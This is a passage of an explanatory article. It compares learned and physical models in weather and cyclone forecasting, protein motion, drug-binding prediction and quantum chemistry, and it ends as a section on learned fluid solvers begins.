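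GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2022, takes the weather at two moments six hours apart and outputs the weather six hours after the second. In training, its developers compared the output with ERA5 and adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the squared error. To make a ten-day forecast, the program feeds each output back in as input for 40 steps. Errors can build up over these steps, so the developers ended the training with runs of up to 12 steps. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model was significantly more accurate than the best single forecast from a physical model on 90% of 1,380 test targets, each a combination of variable, height and time ahead.

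A network trained to minimize squared error predicts something close to the average of the possible futures. Suppose a town is equally likely to reach 36 or 42 degrees in five days, depending on where a weather front goes. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39 degrees, which won't happen in either case. As the forecast gets longer, the network's maps become smoother and their extremes become weaker.

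GenCast, a later DeepMind model, avoids this by drawing samples. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) explains that GenCast generates each 12-hour step by repeatedly removing noise, given the two previous states, then feeds the result back in for the next step. Different random noise leads to a different forecast, so repeated runs form an ensemble. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) report in *GenCast* that the model did better than ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

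To compare ensembles, researchers usually use the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. For members x₁, x₂ and so on, and an outcome y, it is

CRPS = average |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average |xᵢ − xⱼ|

A lower score is better. The first part of the score penalises ensemble members that are far from the outcome, and the second rewards spread among the members. An ensemble gets the best average score when its spread matches the real uncertainty, so a forecaster gains nothing by overstating or understating that uncertainty.

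### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF began running a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physical model in February 2025, and added an ensemble version that July. In December 2025 the US weather agency NOAA introduced learned versions of its global forecast and ensemble. NOAA built them by training GraphCast further on its own analyses, and it pools the learned and physical ensembles. The US National Hurricane Center first used a DeepMind cyclone model in its official forecasts in 2025, as Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

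Forecasting tropical cyclones used to require two kinds of physical model. Large-scale winds steer a storm, so global models were best for predicting its track. Its strength depends on small-scale processes near the core, so forecasters used regional models with much finer grids to predict it. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), published alongside a paper in *Nature* in August, describes one network that predicts both on a 28-kilometre grid. Its developers trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms, which experts had compiled from observations. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the usual rate of progress, that gain would have taken about a decade. Google DeepMind says it is still an open research question how the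 network predicts strength so well on such a coarse grid.

DeepMind's model has also done well on storms that formed after its developers built it. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives results up to September 6, 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's average track errors were lower than those of every other publicly available model, and up to 30% lower than those of the Hurricane Center's official forecast at five days. In forecasting storm strength, it only matched the official forecast, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

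The comparison is a little unfair to human forecasters. Lowry points out that the Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady from one update to the next, because people plan evacuations around them. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, at first shifted far more than the official ones, although they had much lower errors overall.

Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026, allowed a clearer comparison between the two kinds of model. According to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026), the European and US physical ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours three days ahead, and it was also closest on the location. The European and American learned ensembles were also much more accurate on track than their physical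 counterparts. But the physical models did unusually badly on this storm, with track errors more than double their five-year average. It was also the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had ten, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026), so most of the season's evidence about hurricanes comes from there.

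Learned forecasts also take far less computation. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's specialised chips. GenCast takes 8 minutes to produce a 15-day forecast, and the newer WeatherNext models take less than a minute. ECMWF's physical ensemble runs for hours on a supercomputer with tens of thousands of processors, and NOAA estimates that its learned global forecast uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physical one. DeepMind used this efficiency to enlarge its cyclone ensemble from 50 members in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. An outcome with a 1 in 200 chance will usually be missing from a 50-member ensemble but should appear about five times among 1,000 members.

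Weather services issue several forecasts every day for years, so the computation saved by using a learned model soon exceeds the computation used to train it. However, these figures cover only the forecast itself. Data assimilation, which supplies the starting state, still requires a supercomputer in most cases.

### Record-breaking weather

Warnings matter most in extreme weather, which has little effect on average scores. A network fitted to past weather could therefore score well on average and still fail when conditions go beyond anything in its training data.

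*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared how ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast and three learned models, GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi, predicted record-breaking weather over land in 2020. A record was the highest temperature, lowest temperature or strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for a given grid cell and calendar month. The comparison used every case that broke one of these records, which came to 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can break records in many cells and at many hours, so there were far fewer separate events.

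Most of the learned models were more accurate than the physical model across all weather in 2020, but the physical model was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and the temperatures they forecast were too low for hot records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

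Two replies from October 2026 attribute much of the result to averaging. All three learned models output a single forecast that tends toward the mean of the possible futures, while the physical forecast is one possible future, which can reach an extreme. If researchers choose only the cases that turned out extreme, even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low, and it will fall further short as the cases get more extreme. So the growing error doesn't by itself show a failure to extrapolate. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and repeated the test on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record. The physical model was still more accurate.

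The replies therefore tested learned ensembles, which give probabilities. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2, a newer DeepMind ensemble, with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022. At predicting three days ahead whether a heat record would be broken, GenCast and WeatherNext 2 scored 21% and 24% better than the physical ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

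Weather services can easily close part of that gap with the statistical corrections they routinely apply to raw forecasts. When Wessel and colleagues applied such corrections, the physical ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of records entirely, about the same as WeatherNext 2. Its score for predicting records improved by 14% but was still worse than those of both learned models.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind records over land in 2022. Measured against ERA5, all four beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold. For heat, their scores were 18% to 34% better two days ahead and 2% to 10% better ten days ahead. For wind, three were better at the record threshold, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse two days ahead.

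About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records at two days came from cases in which no record fell, where it gave a record less probability. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they are not evidence that it forecasts the heatwaves themselves better. For the other three, the gain was more evenly split between cases with and without a record.

The choice of reference data also changes the ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated part of the earlier 2020 test, using forecasts two days ahead. On temperature records, all three single-forecast learned models beat the physical model when scored against ERA5 but lost to it when scored against ECMWF's operational analysis. In the 2022 test, after the same switch, three of the four learned ensembles generally did worse than the physical model at the heat-record threshold. For observed wind records in the 2020 test, the physical model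 had smaller errors with either reference.

The evidence of a general failure on records is weak for temperature and stronger for wind. Wessel and colleagues also checked their heat results against weather stations, which depend less on any model, and the results held. The most extreme cases remain uncertain because there were few of them. Each record applies to one grid cell and calendar month, and the researchers measured margins in standard deviations of that month's highest temperature from year to year. Only 28 combinations of grid cell and time in 2022 exceeded their heat record by more than two standard deviations, and some of those probably belonged to the same heatwave. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now running its own test on learned ensembles.

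### Strong cyclones

Learned models predict a cyclone's path much better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) studied 178 cyclones with winds of at least 64 knots. For 41 storms in 2025, DeepMind's FGN ensemble gave the storm's true position a higher probability than ECMWF's physical ensemble did in about 90% of cases. But FGN underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

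ECMWF's own learned model had the same fault. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe a persistent tendency of learned models to make storms too weak, and present a correction. According to Lowry, the correction cut the error in strength to about a third of its original size in tests on 2025 storms. In the 2026 season, however, ECMWF applied it only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble.

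The training data are probably much of the cause. ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN's wind strengths stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better analyses. DeepMind's cyclone model is in the same family of networks, but its training included storm strengths from the observational record, and it predicts strength well. If so, better examples can fix the problem.

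There may be no more examples of the rarest storms to train on. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early learned model from Nvidia, on different selections of past weather. One version was trained on all the data, and another on the data without any cyclones of category 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather. But when tested on category 5 storms, the version trained without strong storms could not extrapolate from weaker ones and predicted something much weaker than category 5.

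Versions of FourCastNet trained without strong storms in only one ocean basin did better, showing some skill on category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The same may explain why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rain well, since it resembled heavy rain in other regions. Predicting a local record is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than it seems, and the experiment with withheld cyclones is a stronger one. However, FourCastNet is an old model that makes single forecasts, so newer ensembles might do better on the same test.

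*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the learned model Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physical models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare storms that turned sharply, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### The growth of small errors

In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow quickly. A small temperature difference in one place can change where a thunderstorm forms, and within days the effect spreads to whole weather systems. This "butterfly effect" limits how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather, even with nearly perfect measurements.

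In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather, a learned model, reproduces the butterfly effect. They made very small changes to the starting state and tracked how the forecasts diverged. The differences grew very fast at first in a physical model, as theory predicts, but not in Pangu-Weather. The Pangu-Weather result would mean that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit, which is wrong. When they made the initial changes about as large as the errors in present-day starting states, the two models behaved much more alike.

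Pangu-Weather can forecast well and still misrepresent the butterfly effect because the errors in today's starting conditions are far larger than a butterfly's disturbance. Its failure to amplify such small disturbances therefore barely reduces its accuracy. But that failure is a reason not to use such a model to study the limits of prediction, or assume that it responds correctly to every change a scientist makes to the simulated atmosphere.

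### Hybrids and the problem of future climates

NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google published in 2024, keeps part of the physical model. A conventional solver computes the large-scale movement of the air from the equations. A neural network replaces the parametrisations and supplies the effects of clouds, radiation and other small-scale processes in each column of the atmosphere. The developers trained the two together by running forecasts of up to several days, comparing them with ERA5, and adjusting the network to reduce the error of the complete forecast. Training therefore fitted the network to the solver, whereas researchers who fit a parametrisation separately often have to retune the model after adding it.

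NeuralGCM was competitive with purely learned models for forecasts of up to ten days, and its ensemble was competitive with ECMWF's for up to 15 days. It could also run for decades when given observed sea temperatures. At a coarse resolution, 22 of 37 such runs stayed stable for 40 years, and the model followed the observed warming. But its developers report that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. When they raised sea temperatures by 1 or 2 degrees, its response resembled that of physical climate models, but with a 4-degree increase it drifted away from what they expected.

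Climate projection is harder for a learned model than a ten-day forecast for several reasons, the most basic being a lack of examples. ERA5 contains tens of thousands of six-hour transitions that show how weather changes, but only one history of gradual warming and no examples of a world 3 degrees warmer than today. A place that breaks its own heat record may still resemble a hotter place elsewhere in the data, but the hottest places in a much warmer world would have no such counterpart.

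Developers can also check a ten-day forecast after ten days and learn from its errors, but they can't check a climate projection for 2080 until 2080. And errors accumulate over many more steps in a climate run. At six hours per step, ten days take 40 steps and 50 years take about 73,000, so a bias too small to notice in a forecast can ruin a climate run.

A weather network can also leave out carbon dioxide, the deep ocean and the ice sheets, because they hardly change in ten days. A climate model has to include them, because they determine much of the climate over 50 years. The tuned constants in physical climate models may be wrong for a warmer climate, but carbon dioxide will absorb heat in the same way and energy will still be conserved. Researchers can train a surrogate on the projections of physical models, but they should expect it to inherit those models' errors.

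### What learned forecasts still take from physical models

Most learned forecasters depend on physical models both for their training data, which come from a reanalysis, and for the starting state of each forecast, which comes from physical data assimilation. They can pick up errors from either source. Wessel and colleagues found that the physical ensemble did worse at night, when still, cold air near the ground is hard to model, than by day. The learned ensembles showed a weaker form of the same pattern, possibly because they had learned it from the reanalysis.

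Researchers have begun to remove the second dependence. In 2025 Anna Allen and colleagues published Aardvark Weather, a system that forecasts from satellite, weather station, ship and balloon readings without running a physical model. One network turns the readings into an estimate of the global state, a second predicts how that state will change, and a third produces forecasts for particular places. On a coarse grid, Aardvark beat the US physical global forecast for several variables and lead times. But its training data included ERA5, which was produced with a physical model, so Aardvark still depends on physical modelling for its training.

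ECMWF trained its experimental system GraphDOP only on observations, without reanalysis, to predict later observations from earlier ones. In 2024 its developers reported skilful forecasts up to five days ahead, whereas forecasts from GenCast and ECMWF's physical ensemble extend to 15 days. As of October 2026, Wessel and colleagues still describe such systems as emerging, and most learned forecasts start from a physical analysis.

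## Protein motion and chemistry: simulations as training data

Learned weather models train on decades of observations, with a physical model filling the gaps. Researchers who study how proteins move or how atoms react have far fewer suitable measurements, so they compute many of their training examples from physical rules. Most learned models in these two fields are therefore at least partly surrogates.

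### Why one structure is not enough

AlphaFold 2 gives one shape for each protein, but many proteins work by changing shape. The enzyme adenylate kinase closes around two small molecules, ATP and AMP, so that they can react, then opens to release the products. Other proteins occasionally form a "cryptic" pocket, missing from their usual structure, where a drug could bind.

An *equilibrium ensemble* is the full set of shapes that a molecule takes under given conditions, together with the share of time it spends in each. These shares depend on free energy. If state B has a free energy ΔG higher than state A, then

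time in A / time in B = exp(ΔG / RT)

Here RT is a measure of thermal energy, about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) at room temperature. A difference of 1 kcal/mol gives exp(1/0.6), or about 5, so the protein spends about five times as long in A as in B.

Experiments that measure these shares are slow and often need specially prepared versions of each protein. Molecular dynamics can compute them, but only if a run is long enough for the protein to switch between its states many times. Lewis, Hempel and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning*, estimate that this often takes between 100 microseconds and 10 milliseconds of simulated time.

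### How BioEmu samples shapes

Their alternative is BioEmu, a network from Microsoft Research that generates members of the ensemble directly. It first processes the protein's sequence once, using part of AlphaFold 2. For each structure, it then starts from random noise and removes it in 30 to 50 steps until a protein backbone remains, much as GenCast does with weather maps.

BioEmu generates each structure independently, so energy barriers between a protein's states don't slow the sampling. It can generate 10,000 structures in minutes to a few hours on one graphics card, depending on the protein's size. If a user counts 8,000 open structures and 2,000 closed ones, the open state is lower in free energy by 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.8 kcal/mol.

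No single source of data was good enough to train such a model, so the developers used three. They started with AlphaFold's database of predicted structures, which they processed so that the network would associate each sequence with a varied set of shapes. They then added more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulations of thousands of proteins. Simulations are often too short to visit states in the right proportions, so the developers reweighted them where they could, using Markov state models or experimental data.

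The last source was about 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability, which give the balance between folded and unfolded molecules but no structures. The developers had BioEmu generate rough structures in only eight steps, calculated the fraction that were folded, and adjusted the network to bring that fraction closer to the measured one. Suppose a protein is stable by 2 kcal/mol, so it should be folded about 97% of the time. If only 90% of the generated structures are folded, that corresponds to a stability of only about 1.3 kcal/mol, and training raises the folded share. This stage can also correct errors from the force field.

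### What an error of 1 kcal/mol means

Lewis and colleagues first tested the approach on 12 small proteins whose folding D. E. Shaw Research had simulated on its Anton computer. For each protein, they trained a version of the network on simulations of the other 11 and compared its output with the simulation of that protein. The average free-energy error was 0.74 kcal/mol, ranging from 0.30 for the best protein to 1.63 for the worst. On one graphics card, the original simulations would have taken from 2,000 hours to more than 100,000 hours (over 11 years) per protein. BioEmu took from under a minute to about an hour.

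The full model had an average error of 0.9 kcal/mol against long simulations of 17 other protein domains, and a slightly smaller error against measured stabilities. An error of 1 kcal/mol changes the ratio between two states by a factor of about 5. If a protein divides its time equally between two shapes, BioEmu might predict a split of 84 to 16. If a pocket is open 1% of the time, the prediction could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. That is accurate enough to discover the pocket, but only roughly indicates how often it is open. Standard force fields disagree with each other by about as much, so matching one of them more closely would not necessarily make the model more accurate.

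BioEmu also reproduced many shape changes that experimenters had already found. For proteins whose domains make large movements, it generated 83% of the known structures to within 3 ångströms. For cryptic pockets, it generated the shape that holds a small molecule in 86% of cases but the empty shape in only 56%, although its input contains no small molecule. Lewis and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from a bias in the archive of measured structures, which often has several entries for a protein with something bound and only one or a few without.

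For CD9, a protein involved in cell fusion, BioEmu matched experiment more closely than an earlier molecular dynamics simulation did. Its best closed structure was 1.9 ångströms from the measured one, compared with 4.6 for the simulation. The simulation also produced a third state that has not been observed in experiments, and BioEmu did not predict this state to be stable. BioEmu's other training data may explain the difference, but this is only one protein.

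Training BioEmu took a large amount of simulation, 200 milliseconds, but many users can share the result. Simulating the 12 Anton proteins took about 8 milliseconds in total, or roughly 0.7 milliseconds each. At that rate, 200 milliseconds would cover about 300 proteins, so BioEmu should save more simulation than it required after a few hundred uses. This estimate leaves out the laboratory measurements and the computation used to train the network. BioEmu's errors fell as its developers trained it on more proteins, which is a reason to run more simulations.

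BioEmu handles only single protein chains at 300 kelvin. Users can't specify the acidity, a surrounding membrane or a bound drug, whereas a chemist can include all of these in a molecular dynamics simulation. BioEmu also predicts how often a protein takes each shape but not how quickly it moves between them. Its output depends on the initial prediction from the sequence. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space*, a 2026 review, warns that a wrong starting structure can lead to a wrong ensemble, and gives the immune protein pro-IL-18 as an example.

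### BioEmu2 and motion through time

In November 2026 the same group removed some of these limits with BioEmu2 (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026), a model that also covers complexes of several proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and drug-like molecules. Its free-energy errors were between 0.7 and 1.2 kcal/mol. However, for single proteins and protein pairs, it found only about half as many distinct states as an equally large sample from molecular dynamics. The first BioEmu is still better on single proteins, probably because the developers have not yet trained BioEmu2 on measured stabilities.

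Given a structure and a time interval, BioEmu2 can also generate a structure that the molecule might have reached by the end of that interval. Generating a structure 100 nanoseconds ahead replaces 50 million molecular dynamics steps of 2 femtoseconds each. For 78 systems, the developers compared how quickly the molecules' shapes became unrelated to their earlier shapes in BioEmu2 and in molecular dynamics. Most differences were no larger than those between random halves of the simulation data. Where they were larger, the shapes usually changed too fast in BioEmu2.

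In a more ambitious example, the developers generated 500 trajectories of a fragment of the protein PUMA, which folds only as it binds to a partner called MCL-1. Together they covered more than 3 seconds, thousands of times longer than Anton's one-millisecond run. The fragment reached its known bound position in 78% of them, and in about three quarters of those it first formed a helix in the wrong position. But nearly all the training trajectories lasted a microsecond or less, so a process that takes milliseconds falls outside the training distribution. Gastegger and colleagues advise treating such slow pathways as hypotheses until they have been checked experimentally.

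### Predicting how tightly a drug binds

Drug designers need to know how strongly a candidate molecule binds to its target protein. The most accurate physical method is *free energy perturbation*, or FEP. Simulating a drug as it binds and leaves would take too long, so chemists simulate an artificial change instead. To compare drugs A and B, the program gradually turns A into B by changing the force-field terms for the atoms that differ. It does this once in the protein's pocket and once in water, and the difference in binding is

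ΔΔG = ΔG(A to B in the protein) − ΔG(A to B in water)

If the change raises the free energy by 1 kcal/mol in the protein and by 3 in water, B binds 2 kcal/mol more tightly, or about 28 times more strongly. Each compound takes hours on a graphics card, so chemists can't use the method on millions of candidates.

Boltz-2, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the drug company Recursion, is a learned alternative. It predicts the structure of the protein and drug together, which is called *co-folding*, then estimates the binding strength from that structure. Unlike BioEmu, it learned its main task from experiments, using about 1.2 million measured binding strengths from public databases. In *Boltz-2*, Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of 0.66 with experiment on four well-studied proteins, where 1 would be perfect. The model approached the accuracy of FEP and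 ran over 1,000 times faster. But the correlation was above 0.55 on only three of the eight Recursion projects tested.

### Physics or memory

The variation between projects raises the question of whether such models have learned how molecules interact or have mostly memorized known complexes. A simple check is to test a model that has no information about the target protein. In *STORM* (2026), such a control model still reached a correlation of 0.51 on a public benchmark where Boltz-2 scored 0.62. Much of that score can therefore come from the drug molecules alone. On some common benchmarks, for example, larger molecules tend to bind more tightly.

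Another check is to compare a model's accuracy on cases that are more and less similar to its training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested four co-folding models, including AlphaFold 3, on 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff. The models were much more accurate when the training data contained a similar molecule in a similar position and pocket. On unfamiliar complexes, they usually found the right pocket but put the molecule in the wrong position within it.

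The unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. A conventional docking program given the protein's true shape did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. In practice, nobody knows the exact shape of the pocket in advance, and with protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold 3, the docking program did worse on unfamiliar complexes too. Although Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor, it was no better on unfamiliar complexes, as far as Škrinjar and colleagues could tell.

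Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered the binding pockets in 285 protein-drug complexes. In one test they replaced every amino acid that touched the drug with glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold it. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket. In each test, AlphaFold 3 still put more than half of the drugs it had originally placed correctly in the same position. Experimenters have not measured these altered proteins, and some might still bind the drug weakly, but a drug should not fit into a pocket full of phenylalanine.

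These tests of structure do not directly measure errors in binding strength. *Evaluating Machine Learning Affinity Prediction Methods on Novel Lead Optimization Data* (Rich, Dodda and Price, 2026) compares binding-strength predictions for 43 recently published compounds that target one enzyme, 15-PGDH. The methods are Boltz-2, FEP+, a commercial version of FEP, and Vina, a fast conventional scoring formula. The table gives each method's rank correlation with experiment, which is 1 when the method puts the compounds in exactly the right order.

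| Method | All 43 compounds | Changes to a familiar core (18) | New region of the pocket (13) | Known group on a new core (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEP+ | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Boltz-2 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Vina | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Number of heavy atoms | 0.09 | 0.55 | −0.44 | −0.15 |

Boltz-2 did as well as FEP+ on small changes to familiar molecules, but counting the atoms did nearly as well. In the series that reached into a new part of the pocket, most compounds were more potent than the published molecule they came from, by up to 500 times. Boltz-2 predicted that none would be, so a chemist who relied on it would not have made any of them. The groups are small, and the difference between Boltz-2 and FEP+ was statistically significant only for all 43 compounds together. The original designers had used FEP+ to help choose the compounds in that series,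 which favours FEP+ in predicting whether they would be more potent, though less clearly in ranking them.

The binding strength that Boltz-2 predicts also seems to depend little on the structure it predicts. For two compounds, Rich and colleagues found that a second run put part of the molecule in a very different position, but the predicted strength hardly changed. A physical calculation should be sensitive to such a difference.

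*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), however, describes a case in which Boltz-2's training data contained an error that its predictions did not repeat, which one researcher took as a sign that it had learned some physics. Boltz-2 also correctly identified the weakest compound in the new-pocket series, which was too bulky to fit easily. Newer models may do better. Scientific American reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, says its IsoDDE model outperforms both Boltz-2 and physical methods, but the company has not disclosed how it works. The evidence suggests that the models outsiders have been able to test have some general knowledge of shape and chemistry but are strongly biased toward known complexes. They are most useful for quickly ranking variations on familiar drugs, and physical calculation is still the safer choice for new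 ones.

### Density functional theory

Most of the force fields in these simulations treat bonds as springs, so they can't describe chemical reactions, in which bonds break and form. Describing reactions requires calculating how the electrons behave. The exact quantum description, the wavefunction, depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. For the 10 electrons of a water molecule, storing it with only 10 grid points for each of the 30 coordinates would take 10^30 numbers.

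*Density functional theory*, or DFT, works mainly with the electron density, which is the amount of electron charge at each point in space. On the same grid, the density requires only 10^3 numbers, however many electrons there are. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density determines a molecule's lowest energy. In practice, chemists calculate it as

E = kinetic energy + attraction to the nuclei + repulsion between electrons + E_xc

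The last term, the exchange-correlation energy, accounts for the quantum effects that the other terms leave out. Nobody has a practical exact formula for it, so chemists choose from many approximations, called functionals. The computer starts with a guessed density, calculates how electrons would behave in the resulting electric field, and uses the result to compute a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing.

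The computing time for standard density functional theory (DFT) calculations grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule ten times as large takes about a thousand times as long. Molecular dynamics based on DFT also needs a new calculation at every time step, so it is usually limited to small systems and short simulated times.

### Learned force fields

A learned force field, which chemists often call a machine-learned interatomic potential, skips the electrons. A network takes the elements and positions of the atoms and estimates an energy ε for each atom, mainly from its neighbours within a few ångströms. Then

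E = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, and the force on atom i = −∂E/∂rᵢ

where rᵢ is the atom's position. An atom has about the same number of close neighbours in a large molecule as in a small one, so the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. A system ten times as large takes about ten times as long. This also makes it possible to train on small systems and simulate larger ones, although electric charges act over longer distances than many of these networks cover.

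Training such networks requires a very large number of DFT calculations. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) describes the largest collection for molecules, which Meta released with partners including Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, including pieces of proteins, metal complexes and battery electrolytes. The calculations took billions of core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour), or an average of at least 14 core-hours per calculation. At 14 core-hours per step, a nanosecond of molecular dynamics with a million steps would take about 14 million core-hours, although in practice starting each step from the previous step's electron density can save time. Berkeley Lab estimates that a trained network can give results of similar quality about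 10,000 times faster.

Meta then combined most of OMol25 with DFT data on catalysts, crystals and other materials to train *UMA* (2025), a family of general-purpose models. The combined data covered about half a billion structures. UMA's developers found that a single model could match or beat specialized models on a range of tasks without further training.

General-purpose models still make errors on unfamiliar structures, and these errors are sometimes systematic. In 2024 Bowen Deng and colleagues tested three earlier materials models on surfaces, crystal defects and atoms moving between sites. All three consistently underestimated the energies and forces. Their training data consisted mostly of atoms near their resting positions, with few strained arrangements, so they predicted materials that were too soft. Because the error was regular, training on even one additional DFT calculation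 could correct much of it, but a user has to know about the problem first.

More varied data should also help, and OMol25 includes separate tests on reactions, measured crystal structures and unusual charged molecules. Many older models were not trained on anything like its larger and more complex molecules. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared how nearly 60 models represent molecules and materials internally. The best models had similar representations of structures close to their training data. When structures were very different from that data, nearly all the models' representations lost much of the information needed to tell them apart.

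### A learned functional

Kellner and colleagues noted that learned force fields can now match DFT so closely that DFT's own errors often matter more. Microsoft Research tried to reduce those errors at their source. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025) introduced Skala, a network that replaces only the exchange-correlation formula in the DFT calculation.

Skala's training examples came from wavefunction calculations, which are more accurate than DFT but require so much computation that chemists can run them only on small molecules. In the most common high-accuracy method, doubling a molecule's size multiplies the computation by about 128. Skala's typical error was about 1 kcal/mol for the energy needed to break a small molecule into separate atoms. It took about as much computation as simpler functionals, which are usually much less accurate. Across a wider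 range of reactions, it was about as accurate as the best conventional functionals that require more computation.

Skala is slower than a learned force field because it still has to solve for the electrons, but it keeps more of the physics. Its results are mainly for molecules made of lighter, common elements, so they don't show that it works equally well for metals or large crystals.

### Fewer single answers, more training sets

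Chemists used to run most simulations to answer a question about one molecule, but they increasingly run them to train networks that will answer many such questions. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Study on Understanding How Proteins Function with Artificial Intelligence* reports that Microsoft has released more than 100 milliseconds of the simulations behind BioEmu. Ryczko, Zin and colleagues ran about 80,000 FEP calculations to add to the experimental data for training and testing binding models in drug design (*On improving experimental binding affinity predictions with synthetic data*).

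Researchers also use simulations to check the networks' predictions. After Boltz-2 had ranked 460,160 purchasable compounds against the protein TYK2, Passaro and colleagues ran FEP, a slower method, on the top 10 and on 10 random ones. FEP predicted that 8 of the top 10 would bind and that none of the random ones would. Only laboratory tests can confirm that the compounds bind.

Lewis and colleagues expect molecular dynamics to be used increasingly in these two ways, and they see the same change under way in quantum chemistry. Physical calculations will still be needed to answer individual questions when a molecule or its surroundings are unlike the training data. An error in one calculation can also affect every later stage of training, because wavefunction calculations can train a functional, DFT with that functional can train a force field, and simulations with that force field can train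 a model like BioEmu. These models therefore still need laboratory measurements, such as the protein stabilities used for BioEmu.

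## Fluid flow and living cells: learned models against simple baselines

In the fields covered so far, learned models mostly competed with slow calculations or slow experiments. In the two fields covered here, they often lose to simpler or established methods, which researchers call *baselines*. For simple fluid flows, many learned models do worse than a well-chosen and properly set up equation solver. For living cells, networks trained on millions of examples have often done worse than simply predicting an average.

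### What a learned equation solver does

A partial differential equation relates how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. One of the simplest, the advection equation, describes a pattern drifting in a steady current:

∂u/∂t = −c ∂u/∂x

Here u could be the concentration of dye in a river and c the speed of the water. If there is more dye downstream of a point than upstream, the water arriving there carries less dye than the water leaving, so the concentration falls. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe real fluids, also include pressure and friction. In these equations the fluid also carries its own motion along, which makes turbulence possible.

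A standard solver stores the flow on a grid and steps it forward in time. A learned solver replaces some or all of those steps with a network. The Fourier neural operator, for example, takes early snapshots of a flow and outputs later ones. Each of its layers splits the flow into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longer waves by fitted numbers and adds them back together. It was trained on simulated flows, so it is a surrogate. In other designs, a standard solver runs on a coarse grid and a network corrects its output.

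A *physics-informed neural network* needs no simulated examples. The network represents the solution to one problem, and training reduces how much it violates the equation. But training has to start again for each new problem and usually takes hours or days, while a standard solver takes minutes at most.

### How often the speed-ups were real

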